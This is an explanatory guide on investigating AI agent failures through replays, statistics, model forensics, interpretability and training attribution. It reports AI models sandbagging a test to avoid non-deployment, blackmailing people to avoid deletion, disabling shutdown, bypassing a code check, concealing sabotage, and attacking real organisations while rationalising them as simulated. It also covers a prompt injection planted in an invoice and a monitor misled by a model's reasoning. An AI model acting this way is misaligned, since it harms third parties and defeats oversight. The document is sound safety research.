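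To test a cause, investigators have to change the suspect itself and leave the agent to choose its own action. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe four ways to change what an agent sees while keeping the rest of the restored system fixed. Each has a use in the invoice case:

| Change | In the invoice case |
|---|---|
| Repair the history | Put the payment rule back into the input |
| Insert neutral text of the same length | Replace the planted line with an ordinary delivery note |
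| Give the same text a different source | Present the planted line as a message from the employee |
| Insert the suspected error into a sound run | Add the planted line to a genuine invoice |

Replacing text with neutral text gives a better comparison than deleting it, because deletion also shortens the input. A text's effect can also depend on its source. In one experiment that Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, models openly corrected a wrong claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when researchers moved the same words from the model's own reasoning to a message from a user, a tool or a memory file.

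Investigators also need to check whether the suspected cause had already affected anything else. If the agent had read the planted line and then saved a note that the account was verified, removing the line from the invoice would leave the note in place. The replay would combine an invoice without the line and a note that resulted from it, which might never happen in reality. In that case, investigators should restore a state from before the agent opened the invoice.

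### Check that the replay matches the original run

A replay is useful only if the restored system behaves like the one that failed. Investigators often check this by comparing hashes of the saved state, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp showed that two systems can have matching hashes and still behave differently.

They took snapshots of a test environment in 24 states. Tools in the environment failed at random, 5% of the time in one version and 20% in the other. They restored each snapshot five times, started the random-number generator from the same seed as in the live run, and compared what followed. A fixed script issued the commands instead of a language model, so any difference had to come from the environment.

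| Comparison | Tools fail 5% of the time | Tools fail 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| The five restored copies agree with one another | 24 of 24 states | 24 of 24 states |
| The restored copies differ from the live run | 9 of 24 states | 20 of 24 states |
| The restored copies differ from the live run after the stream's position is also restored | 0 of 24 states | 0 of 24 states |

Using the seed alone had restarted the random sequence from the beginning, so tools in the copies failed at different moments than in the live run. The copies diverged from the live run about as often as they would have with unrelated random numbers. Comparing the copies only with one another would have been falsely reassuring, because they all started from the same wrong position in the sequence.

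The script retried any tool that failed, and the final result was the same in every case, so checking only the outcomes would have missed the difference. Pakhomov and Nijkamp do not know whether such differences would change what a language model does. They could in the invoice case, where the agent might ask for confirmation in one run but not another if the employee directory failed to respond in only one of them.

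Canale and Soulis avoided this problem because the tools in their simulated shop contain no randomness. They also checked every restoration against the recorded results, which most researchers don't do. Pakhomov and Nijkamp looked at several methods that rerun agents from the middle of a run, and none of the papers on them reported how often an unchanged replay matched the original.

#### Exact and statistical replay

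That missing figure is the replay agreement rate, the share of unchanged replays that reproduce what the original run did. It depends on what the investigator compares. Ten unchanged replays of step 6 might all be worded differently from the original, while eight still pay the fraudster's account. The agreement rate is then 0% for wording and 80% for the payment. Investigators should choose what to compare, and the rate they will accept, before they see the results.

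An exact replay gives the system the same inputs and the same random numbers, so it repeats the original run step for step. If the investigator then makes a change, any later difference must come from that change. One changed replay can therefore show that the change altered this run. However, a change such as removing a sentence also alters how the later random draws fall, so it is better to repeat the changed run several times with different random numbers.

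In a statistical replay, single runs differ, but each outcome should occur as often as it would have in the original system, so investigators have to compare rates over many replays. The original failure happened only once, which leaves them no original rate to compare with, but they can check that the failure recurs. If 20 unchanged replays produced no payment, the restored state might be missing something important. But an agent that pays in 10% of runs would also produce no payments in 20 replays about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12).

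Customers generally can't replay a run exactly when the model is on a provider's servers, because they control neither the server load nor the random draws. Pakhomov and Nijkamp warn that exact replay may be unavailable for such models, and it was unavailable on the one service they tried. The company should therefore plan for statistical replay.

A company that runs an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, can keep the model unchanged, record the random draws and process requests without other customers' traffic. Two-thirds of the failures in ReplayRCA came from open-weight agents, which Canale and Soulis chose partly for this reason. They drew new random numbers every time, so they still ran five continuations of each version.

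### How many replays the invoice case needs

Suppose the company saved the full input to step 6. Investigators replay that step with a simulated payment tool, so no more money goes to the fraudster. They run five replays with the planted line and five with neutral text in its place, and the payment rule stays missing in all ten. The agent pays in four of the five replays with the planted line and in none of the five with neutral text.

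The failure rate in replays with the line is much higher than the three in ten seen when the agent repeats the whole task. The two rates can differ because the replays all start at the point where the agent is about to pay, while a fresh run may take a different route.

Fisher's exact test shows how easily chance could produce such a result. Four of the ten replays ended in payment, and there are 210 ways to choose four replays from ten. If the line made no difference, all 210 would be equally likely. In five of them, all four payments fall among the replays with the line, and in another five they all fall among those without it. The two-sided p-value, the probability of a split at least this uneven in either direction, is therefore

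p = 10 ÷ 210 ≈ 0.048

This is just below 0.05, the usual limit for calling a result statistically significant. If the agent had also paid once without the line, 52 of the 252 possible arrangements of the five payments would be at least as uneven, giving p = 52 ÷ 252 ≈ 0.21. Five replays of each version are too few to rely on, because a single payment can change whether the result is significant.

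With more replays, the same payment rates give much clearer results:

| Replays of each version | 80% pay with the line, 0% without | 80% with, 20% without | 80% with, 60% without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.048 | 0.21 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.0007 | 0.023 | 0.63 |
| 20 | Below 0.0001 | 0.0004 | 0.30 |
| 100 | Below 0.0001 | Below 0.0001 | 0.003 |

These p-values assume that the replays match the stated rates exactly, which they rarely do. If the line raises the chance of payment from 20% to 80%, an experiment with five replays of each version will give a p-value below 0.05 only 38% of the time. With ten of each, this rises to 64%, and with twenty to about 96%. An investigator who rules out the planted line because five replays of each version showed no significant difference will therefore often be wrong. Investigators should also fix the number of replays in advance, because adding more until p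 drops below 0.05 raises the risk of a false alarm.

A small p-value doesn't show that the line was a contributing factor. In the bottom right cell of the table, the line almost certainly raises the payment rate, but the agent still pays 60% of the time without it. The loss would probably have happened anyway, so the line fails the ATSB's 66% test. If the agent pays only 20% of the time without the line, it declines 80% of the time and the line passes.

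Investigators also have to test the missing rule, alone and together with the line. Twenty replays of each of the four combinations might give these results:

| Planted line | Payment rule | Payments in 20 replays |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Missing, as in the incident | 16 |
| Replaced by neutral text | Missing | 4 |
| Present | Restored | 3 |
| Replaced by neutral text | Restored | 0 |

Replacing the line alone prevents most of the payments, and so does restoring the rule alone. This would mean that the loss needed both faults in most cases, so both would count as contributing factors. If the second and third rows had stayed near 16 and only the fourth had fallen to 0, either fault would have been enough to cause the loss.

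## Find out why the model chose the act

Replays of the invoice case might show that the planted line and the missing payment rule both contributed to the payment. They would not explain why the agent still paid in the three replays that restored the rule. The model may have taken the planted line for company policy, or it may have paid despite recognising that nobody at the company had waived the account check.

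Researchers call this kind of inquiry model forensics. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, sets out the approach and announces a paper with six case studies. The post classes a harmful act as misalignment if the AI system knew that the act violated the user's intent and proceeded anyway, and as a mistake if the system caused harm without realising it. It treats a motive as a simple factor that helps explain a model's behaviour in many different situations. Words such as "motive" and "knew" need not imply a humanlike mind.

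The right remedy depends on why the model chose the act. Suppose a model deletes the code that monitors it. If it was confused, perhaps trying to make the program faster, a filter that holds destructive commands until a person approves them should be enough. If it meant to escape monitoring, it would look for a way around the filter, so the developer would need stronger and more expensive protection. In the invoice case, labelling text from outside the company would help a model that had misread the planted line, but not one that ignored the rule in order to finish the job.

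### Harmful acts with ordinary explanations

The post lists ten alarming behaviours for which researchers later found less alarming explanations. In one simulated scenario, Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people who were about to delete it, which looked like self-preservation. But the prompt had told it to consider what its situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Without that instruction, the blackmail rate fell from 86% to 18%. In another test, models disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down before they finished some maths problems. They stopped doing this when the researchers made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority.

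A model may also suspect that it is being tested and misjudge the test's purpose. Gemini 3.1 Pro often treated odd situations as puzzles that needed an unconventional solution, or as simulations without consequences. Some Gemini models recognised that a test was meant to detect a particular bad action and took that action on purpose.

The post selects these cases to make a point, so they don't show how often an alarming act has an innocent cause. Some of the explanations are only partly reassuring. Opus 4.1 still blackmailed people in 18% of runs without the instruction. In another of the ten cases, Claude Mythos Preview took overly aggressive actions because its drive to complete the task outweighed the risk. Anthropic has since classified reckless actions by the same model as misalignment. A model that notices a risk but gives it too little weight is hard to classify as either misaligned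 or mistaken.

### Test one explanation against another

The post illustrates the procedure with Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model. Its task was to add an automatic check for certain coding errors to a software library and then save its work. The library was already full of such errors, so the new check blocked the save. The model could either fix them all or violate its instructions by bypassing the check. It bypassed the check in 13% of runs.

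1. The researchers read the runs and formed rival explanations. Kimi's reasoning traces often contained remarks such as "Fixing the errors would be a lot of work", which suggested laziness. Alternatively, the model might have believed that it was not supposed to touch the old errors.
2. They looked for predictions on which the explanations disagreed. A lazy model should take the shortcut less often when there are fewer errors to fix. A mistaken one should sometimes advise a third party in the same situation to leave the errors alone.
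3. They changed the task and compared rates. With fewer errors, the shortcut became steadily rarer. When they asked about a third party, the model never advised leaving the errors.
4. They tested whether the model would hide what it had done, by letting it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. A model with something to hide should choose the narrow review more often after taking the shortcut than after honest work. They never saw this.

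The post concludes that the laziness was real and that there was no substantial evidence of misalignment. It adds that this conclusion could easily be wrong, because Kimi may have recognised the test, misunderstood the choice of review, or been willing to cut corners but not to conceal it. In the last case, Kimi would be knowingly disobeying in the open, which is misalignment by the post's own definition but which the review test cannot detect.

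Aditya and Gerson, in *Why did my model do that*, investigated four more cases:

| Behaviour | What the researchers changed | Rate before and after | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 deliberately failed an arithmetic test after reading that a high score would prevent its deployment | Made clear that the user was not asking for a low score | 60.5% to 4.2% | Whether the same explanation holds for OpenAI's o3 |
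| DeepSeek R1 concealed that an earlier copy of itself had sabotaged a test to keep AI out of weapons | Attributed the sabotage to an employee | 46.9% to 7.4% | Why R1 followed its earlier copy |
| Kimi K2 Thinking read the answer to a guessing game from a file | Made the game's hints always correct, instead of 70% of the time | 76.8% to 8.1% | Whether it considered this legitimate |
| Kimi K2.5, asked to improve a funding email, warned investors that the company helped to persecute a minority | Made the company's surveillance track vehicles instead of people | 65% to 35% | How its other motives combine |

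The first case looked like self-preservation, but R1's reasoning traces showed confusion about whether the user wanted a low score. When the researchers ran a control in which a low score had the bad consequence, R1 scored below 50% in only 5 of 432 runs, so it could do the arithmetic. The clarification reduced deliberate failure in o3 from 31.6% to zero. Aditya and Gerson are less confident about o3 because they could not read its full reasoning.

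The funding email shows why investigators have to remove possible motives together as well as one at a time, as with the two faults in the invoice case. Moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden reduced the warning rate only from 65% to 59% by itself. After the researchers had removed several other reasons for a warning, the same change reduced the rate from 19% to 3%. Edits can also have unintended effects. In a variant about forced relocation, a general statement that the company's work was lawful reduced the rate from 62% to 33%, while a statement citing specific laws reduced it only to 46%. Aditya and Gerson could not explain the difference.

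For the unexplained invoice payments, investigators could keep the planted line and the payment rule in the input and vary something else:

| Explanation | Change that should reduce payments | Change that should make little difference |
|---|---|---|
| The model took the line for company policy | Label the line as text from the supplier | Remove the Friday deadline |
| The model thought it was in a test | Add evidence that the money is real | Label the line as text from the supplier |
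| The model put finishing the job above the rule | Offer an approved way to leave an invoice unpaid | Label the line as text from the supplier |

The agent paid in only 15% of these replays, so detecting a fall to 5% would take about 200 replays of each version.

### A claim about belief that Anthropic withdrew

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security tests. The models' task was to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of data. They were told in their prompts that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

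- Claude Mythos 5 published harmful code in a public software library. Fifteen outside computers installed it, and the model then entered a security company's database.
- An unreleased research model lost its assigned target, broke into an unrelated organisation's system, and stopped when it recognised a real company.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was nearly identical to the fictional one.

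Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude regularly called the internet a simulation in its reasoning traces. In September it wrote that "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed" based on Claude's own statements. In its new assessment, Anthropic found two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify its actions, and recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could lead to harm.

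### What reasoning traces leave out

Reading the trace is still the best way to form hypotheses, as with R1's confusion about the arithmetic test. The text of a trace can also influence the act. When Aditya and Gerson repeatedly replaced sentences about the earlier copy while R1 was reasoning, R1's concealment rate fell from 46.9% to 33.0%. Those sentences contributed, but most of the concealment remained without them.

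A trace can also omit the consideration that matters most. In replays of the Opus 4.7 incident, the model's reasoning questioned whether it had permission in only 1.5% of runs, yet permission strongly affected its behaviour. A notice that access was forbidden cut the share of runs in which it engaged with the real company's site from about 69% to 23%, and an explicit instruction cut it to zero.

A model's stated reasons can also misrepresent how much each reason mattered. When Kimi K2.5 had to record a justification for each change to the funding email, it cited investor protection in 100% of its warnings, the law in 97% and ethics in 84%. But removing the ethical problem reduced warnings by 30 percentage points, about three times as much as removing any other single reason. These figures come from particular models and tasks, so we can't infer from them how often traces in general omit or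 distort an influence.

A misleading reasoning trace can also impair an investigator's judgement. Anthropic ran one of its monitors, a language model system that looks for dangerous behaviour, on the Mythos 5 transcript. The monitor flagged about 50% of the actions when it could not read the model's reasoning, but about 1% when it could, because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real. Investigators can guard against this by judging the tool calls and results before reading the model's reasoning.

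### The model's later explanation

Investigators can also pause a replay and ask the model what it is doing and why, but the answer depends heavily on how they ask. After Kimi K2 Thinking had read the secret number from the file, it called this legitimate about 80% of the time. It never did so when the researchers described the same act as someone else's. Opus 4.7 said in 75% of answers that it was authorised to attack the real company. When asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's system, it conceded every time that it was not authorised. The more specific question may have improved the model's judgement, or it may have pushed the model to agree with the questioner.

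Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13% of answers, and in 27% when Anthropic described the answer as a private note. When it admitted some risk, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases it then claimed to be certain that everything was simulated, and in only 7% did it stop or limit its actions. Anthropic points out that these contradictory answers cannot all be honest reports of what the model believed.

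A model's later explanation of its act is more useful when it agrees with an experiment. When Kimi K2.5 was forced to rank its motives for warning investors, it most often put human rights first, which matches the effect of removing the ethical problem. *Misaligned models rate themselves as more harmful* reports a similar agreement between models' descriptions of themselves and their general behaviour. The researchers trained versions of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, which made them behave harmfully in general, and then reversed the change with further training. The models' ratings of their own harmfulness rose and fell with the harmfulness of their output, with correlations between 0.79 and 0.90 among the measures. The study does not establish whether the models were observing themselves or had learned a self-description along with the bad behaviour. A model that estimates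 its general tendencies fairly well also may not be able to explain one particular payment.

### Evidence from inside the model

Activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes text, and interpretability researchers try to work out what they represent. Reading them may reveal information the model had but did not write down. Altering them is a counterfactual test, since a change in behaviour suggests that the model was using that information. An alteration can disturb other things too, so investigators need to compare its effect with those of unrelated alterations of the same size.

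Anthropic's two main tools only read activations. One, a natural language autoencoder, turns them into a written description. Mythos 5's reasoning referred to a simulated environment at 234 actions, and at 44 of these (19%) the description indicated that the environment was real. The other, the template lens, compares an activation with the average activation that precedes a given word. Words of doubt such as "perhaps" registered on this lens at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, and at 8.2% in comparable text.

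Anthropic calls this evidence weak, partly because the autoencoder's descriptions can include made-up details. The autoencoder also described 4% of Mythos 5's reassuring answers as rationalisation, in phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". But the model was writing an argument that its situation was simulated, so these phrases may only describe the text.

To check such readings, Anthropic repeated them and counted only signals that appeared in at least three of five attempts. For the research model, it also used a control group. In 210 answers, the model said that it would not attack a real target but carried on anyway, and 10 of these gave a rationalisation signal. The control group, answers in which the model acknowledged a real target and stopped, gave none. If that group was only the other 15 answers to the same question, this is little reassurance, because a signal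 that occurred at random in 10 of every 210 answers would be absent from all 15 about half the time.

Researchers can also test a tool on models they have trained to have a known hidden behaviour. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg et al., 2026) found that the results depend strongly on how researchers trained the test model. Most test models acquire the behaviour from extra training on examples, and earlier work found such behaviours easy to detect. A tool that succeeds on them may therefore miss a tendency that developed in another way.

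The warning-shot post suggests a harder test that could be applied to any forensic method. Researchers produce two transcripts that show a model sending money to the same wrong account. In the first, the prompt told the model to do so. In the second, the model paid the right person, and the researchers then changed one letter of the payee's address throughout the transcript. A sound method should implicate only the model in the first transcript.

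### How well the evidence supports Anthropic's findings

Anthropic relied most on reading the traces and asking follow-up questions, but its comparisons between edited replays are better evidence of cause.

| Model | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | The model's reading of evidence during the incident, and separate copies' reading of it piece by piece | 1% and 79% judged to be signs of the real internet |
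| Research model | The same comparison, for the period when it was testing whether the internet was real | 31% and 66% |
| Mythos 5 | Added signs that the systems were real, just before it committed to its plan | Reasoning that they might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but harmful steps stayed at about 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Added a flat statement that the system was real | No replay continued by the original route, though 22% looked for a simulated alternative |
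| Research model | Replayed from the point where it had stopped | It stopped again within ten actions in 5.5% of replays |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing that the company was real | Engagement with the site stayed at about two-thirds |

The gap between 1% and 79% probably overstates the bias. The researchers asked the separate copies directly whether the evidence was real, but nobody asked this during the incident. The copies also saw each item without the preceding context, which included the false statement that there was no internet access. Some of the gap may therefore reflect a reasonable inference from that statement.

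The researchers paused the Mythos 5 transcript at different points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. It acknowledged the possibility most often, about 88% of the time, shortly after committing to its plan. That rate fell to about 15% within the next 200 actions, even though signs that it was on the real internet were accumulating. The drop supports the finding that its reasoning was biased.

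It is less certain that Mythos 5 was reckless. The added signs of reality changed its reasoning but not its actions, which looks like indifference to harm. However, a model that demanded far too much proof before accepting that a target was real would behave in much the same way. When the researchers asked directly, only 17% of its answers acknowledged possible effects on real people or systems with the added signs, compared with 10% without them, and the margins of error overlap. The flat statement did stop the original plan. The evidence of recklessness is clearer for Opus 4.7, which said in 89% of answers that the company was real and still did not check whether it had permission.

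A further experiment found that instructions quickly became less effective. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when a reminder of the task's limits came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when three of the model's own turns came in between.

Anthropic acknowledges several weaknesses in its investigation. Language models classified most of the outputs. The replays began partway through a harmful run, so a model may simply have continued the pattern. Its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. METR, an outside evaluation organisation, has agreed to investigate the same incidents.

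### Unclear instructions in the UK AISI tests

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in July 2026. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a security exercise. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to place harmful code in a public software project and used false identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

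Here the testers had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools. OpenAI (2026) writes that the prompt named the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, but did not explain how agents could use the open internet. UK AISI called this omission a "potential contributing cause". It also found that a faulty prompt had made the task look impossible in some runs, though agents also overstepped in other runs where they had the instructions they needed.

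"Potential" is the right word, because the agents stayed within bounds in 112 runs, so the missing instruction was not enough to cause the behaviour. It may still have been necessary in the other ten. To find out, investigators would have to replay those ten runs with and without a clear rule about the internet. The reminder experiment suggests that such a rule would help, but less and less as a run went on.

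In October, UK AISI published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which recreated the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 again frequently reasoned that its human targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. This is better evidence of knowing harm than Anthropic's September experiments provide, although the targets in the recreation were simulated. Models from other companies showed similar but less prominent behaviour. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

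Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared on the same day. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but disagree on why newer models behaved better. The newer models could have been better trained, or they could have recognised that they were being evaluated. Anthropic's September tests leave both explanations open. In its simulated security exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. Whenever the newer models took such an action, they had already stated, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

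If better training explains the improvement, the improvement should largely carry over to real use, but it may not if the models were responding to signs of a test. Developers can secure a test environment without knowing which explanation is right. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) argues that the environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected, and the institute no longer gives agents open internet access by default.

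## Trace a behaviour back to training

Experiments on a finished model can show that it tends to read evidence selectively or to prioritise its task over a rule, but not where the tendency came from. To find the source, investigators have to examine how the developer trained the model.

Training happens in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict a huge body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, it learns to favour the "chosen" answer in a pair over the "rejected" one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader (usually software) scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, along the way.

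Four kinds of evidence can link a behaviour to training. The table lists them from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it supports | Cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The behaviour appears after a certain stage | Something in that stage produced the behaviour or brought it out | One test, repeated on saved checkpoints | Blaming one change when the stage made several |
| The training data contain rewarded examples of it | Training could have taught the behaviour | A search of the data and scores | Assuming that data without such examples are harmless |
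| Data attribution points to particular examples | Those examples may have contributed | A calculation or reading for every example | Trusting a ranking that reflects something else |
| Retraining without the suspected data removes it | The behaviour depended on those data | At least one more training run, preferably several | Removing too little, so that the remaining data still teach the behaviour |

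### Compare checkpoints

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users too readily. They asked the open model OLMo 3 7B a set of 1,000 factual questions that it could answer correctly, then challenged its answers in 11 ways, such as "Are you sure?" After supervised fine-tuning, the model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time. This rose to 32% after preference training and changed little after reinforcement learning.

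This comparison shows that the increase happened during preference training. But that stage introduced new questions, new answers and a new training method at once, so any of them could be responsible. A stage can also bring out a behaviour the model already had. In a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, Rosser and Lee compared a version of OLMo 3 before and after fine-tuning. The earlier version often failed to act as a chatbot. When they started the earlier version's reasoning with the word "Okay", or counted only its usable answers, the two versions behaved more alike, and for some behaviours the difference disappeared.

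Checkpoints from within a single stage avoid part of this problem. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, used four checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, without safety training. The researchers tested whether the run had taught the model to pursue the grader's approval instead of its developers' intentions. Both aims usually produce the same answer, so the researchers had to make them conflict.

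To test honesty, they trained two copies each of an early and a late checkpoint, one copy on each of two sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task no matter what, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Each copy was then given a coding task that it could complete only by using a certain tool, and had to promise a supervisor not to use that tool.

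| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The researchers used all four checkpoints to test preferences about coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. The grader's influence again grew during the run, though the evidence was mixed on two of the four main coding tests. The checkpoints' behaviour changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as those between users and EU law, so the later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to every authority. Højmark and colleagues also considered whether later checkpoints absorbed the documents better, or remembered them more often because they reasoned for longer, and concluded that neither explained the rise.

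This is good evidence that the tendency grew during the run, but it does not show which tasks or rewards caused the growth. Finding that out would require a second run with some of them changed.

### Look for rewarded examples

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's frequent mentions of goblins to a particular reward. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers. When the habit grew with GPT-5.4, staff found that it was concentrated among users who had selected the "Nerdy" personality. This personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so its responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses did.

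That alone did not show that training was the cause, because the Nerdy system prompt told the model to be playful. OpenAI therefore compared answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same training tasks that did not contain them. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to answers with these words. As training continued, mentions increased by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt as with it, even though the reward applied only with the prompt. One likely reason is that developers reused the model's answers as examples in later training.

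OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, but reported no figures for a model retrained this way. The drop in mentions that it did report came from withdrawing the Nerdy personality, which removed the prompt but did not change the model's training. GPT-5.5, whose training began before OpenAI found the cause, mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never offered that personality. The reward very probably contributed to the behaviour, but only a comparison with a retrained model would show how much.

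Training data can cause a behaviour even when a search finds no examples that reward it. In the preference data for OLMo 3, Blank and colleagues found only 11 conversations (0.004%) in which a user corrected a fact, and none in which the model wrongly gave in. The chosen answers agreed with users slightly less often than the rejected ones (5.9% against 6.4%). Training on these data still made the model more sycophantic.

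### Attribute the behaviour to particular examples

Data attribution methods estimate how much each training example contributed to a behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) distinguishes verbatim attribution, which searches the training text for near-exact copies of an output, from gradient-based attribution. Verbatim attribution can find the source of a memorised passage, but a general tendency such as sycophancy may have no matching text.

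A gradient describes how to adjust a model's weights to make a given answer more likely. If the gradient of a training example points in the same direction as the gradient of the behaviour, learning the example also makes the behaviour more likely. A common score is the cosine of the angle between them:

s = (gₑ · g_b) ÷ (‖gₑ‖ ‖g_b‖)

Here gₑ is the gradient of the example and g_b is the gradient of the behaviour. The score is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposed.

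*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tested such methods on a behaviour with a known cause. A small model had learned to associate the made-up word "QZXBT" with the prompt "frobnitz". Early in a reinforcement learning run, it received a bonus for some of its answers that contained the word. The methods found the answers that had earned the bonus at more than four times the chance rate, but ranking answers by gradient size, without any reference to the behaviour, worked about as well. Both approaches mostly detected which training steps had received the bonus. Within those steps, every method was close to chance, partly because the software had stored only one combined gradient per step.

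Other methods don't use gradients. One uses a language model to assess whether each example would encourage the behaviour. Another uses a probe, a small classifier, to score the activations each example produces. Rosser and Lee compared these methods on a mixture of 6,000 ordinary conversations and 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which make a model broadly misaligned when it is trained on them. They used each method to select 6,000 examples to remove before retraining.

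| Method | Share of the risky examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random choice | 50% | 13.9% |
| Gradients (EK-FAC) | 71% | 12.2% |
| Probe | 76% | 2.7% |
| Language model as judge | 97% | 0% |

The gradient method also used the most compute. In the main experiment, scoring 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the dataset, took about two hours on eight Nvidia H200 chips. At that rate, scoring the full dataset would take more than a week.

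### Retrain without the suspected data

A developer can apply the but-for test to training by removing the suspected data, retraining the model and checking whether the behaviour still appears. To check whether having less data would have had the same effect, the developer trains a second model with the same number of randomly chosen examples removed. In an earlier, closely matched version of the QZXBT experiment, removing the answers that had earned the bonus reduced the behaviour by 15 to 35 percentage points, and random removal had no effect.

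Each version of the model, with and without the suspect data, needs several training runs. When Nautiyal trained three models with identical settings, the planted behaviour appeared in 100%, 40% and 70% of test prompts. A developer who retrained only once could easily mistake a difference like this for the effect of removing the data.

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* studied another version of OLMo, which had become willing to comply with certain harmful requests during preference training. Blank and colleagues report that removing the 30,000 training pairs most strongly linked to the behaviour reduced it by 63%.

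Tracing a behaviour back to training data often fails. For each of seven ordinary chatbot behaviours, Rosser and Lee removed the 10% of fine-tuning examples that each attribution method ranked highest, then retrained the model. Removing these examples had a clearly larger effect than removing random ones only for refusal of harmful requests. About 0.2% of the examples told users that their feelings were valid, or something similar, yet the retrained models said this as often as before. Most of the behaviours even appeared in a model trained only on coding problems. The training runs were small, so the results may not apply to a full one.

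An investigator can also wrongly dismiss data that caused a behaviour because removing it had little effect. Blank and colleagues filtered out up to 60,000 of about 260,000 preference pairs and found little effect on sycophancy. They then tested a section of the data in which a large model had written every chosen answer and a very small model every rejected one. The large model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the small one. Training on this section alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, compared with 0.6% when the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected labels throughout the section.

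The cause was therefore the contrast between the two models, spread thinly over the pairs. The effect was overdetermined, as with the two hunters. About 75,000 pairs were enough to produce the full effect, and removing 60,000 still left enough to produce it.

#### A developer's test: Claude Mythos 5

Anthropic used several of these methods to look for the source of the biased reasoning it had found in Mythos 5. Mild forms appeared in 3.4% of reinforcement learning episodes early in training and 2.0% late. The decline suggests that the rewards did not generally favour such reasoning, although the average could hide an increase in a few tasks.

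Anthropic then examined some deliberately impossible tasks that it had left out of the released model's training. The model earned a reward on these tasks only if it accepted failure without trying to get around the obstacle. Anthropic had trained one version of Mythos 5 with early forms of the tasks and one without, and it released the version without them, which staff found more usable. For the later analysis, it compared two training branches that started from the same checkpoint. It tested them on 12 simulated scenarios and scored them from 1 to 10, with higher scores for more biased reasoning.

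| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Shared checkpoint | 5.2 |
| Branch with more of these alignment tasks | 2.8 |
| Released Mythos 5 | 4.1 |

Anthropic now says that leaving out the tasks was a mistake that likely contributed to the model's misalignment. The comparison supports this, but the released version also had a new penalty for asking unnecessary questions, so the tasks may not account for the whole difference. Anthropic also reports only one branch of each kind. The score was already 5.2 before the branches split, so the missing tasks explain why training did not correct the bias further, but not how it arose. Anthropic found no single root cause.

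An experiment that adds good data also leaves the cause uncertain. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 models blackmailed people in tests. They largely blame gaps in safety training, which left the models to fall back on what they had learned in pretraining, probably including science fiction about hostile AI. Adding documents about Claude's intended character and stories about well-behaved AI reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. But the science fiction stayed in the pretraining data, so the result is better evidence that the added data helps than that the science fiction caused the blackmail.

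### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI published two explanations of the update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. It released the update on 24 and 25 April, changed the system prompt on the night of the 27th and began restoring the previous version the next day. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published that week, attributed the behaviour to too much focus on short-term feedback.
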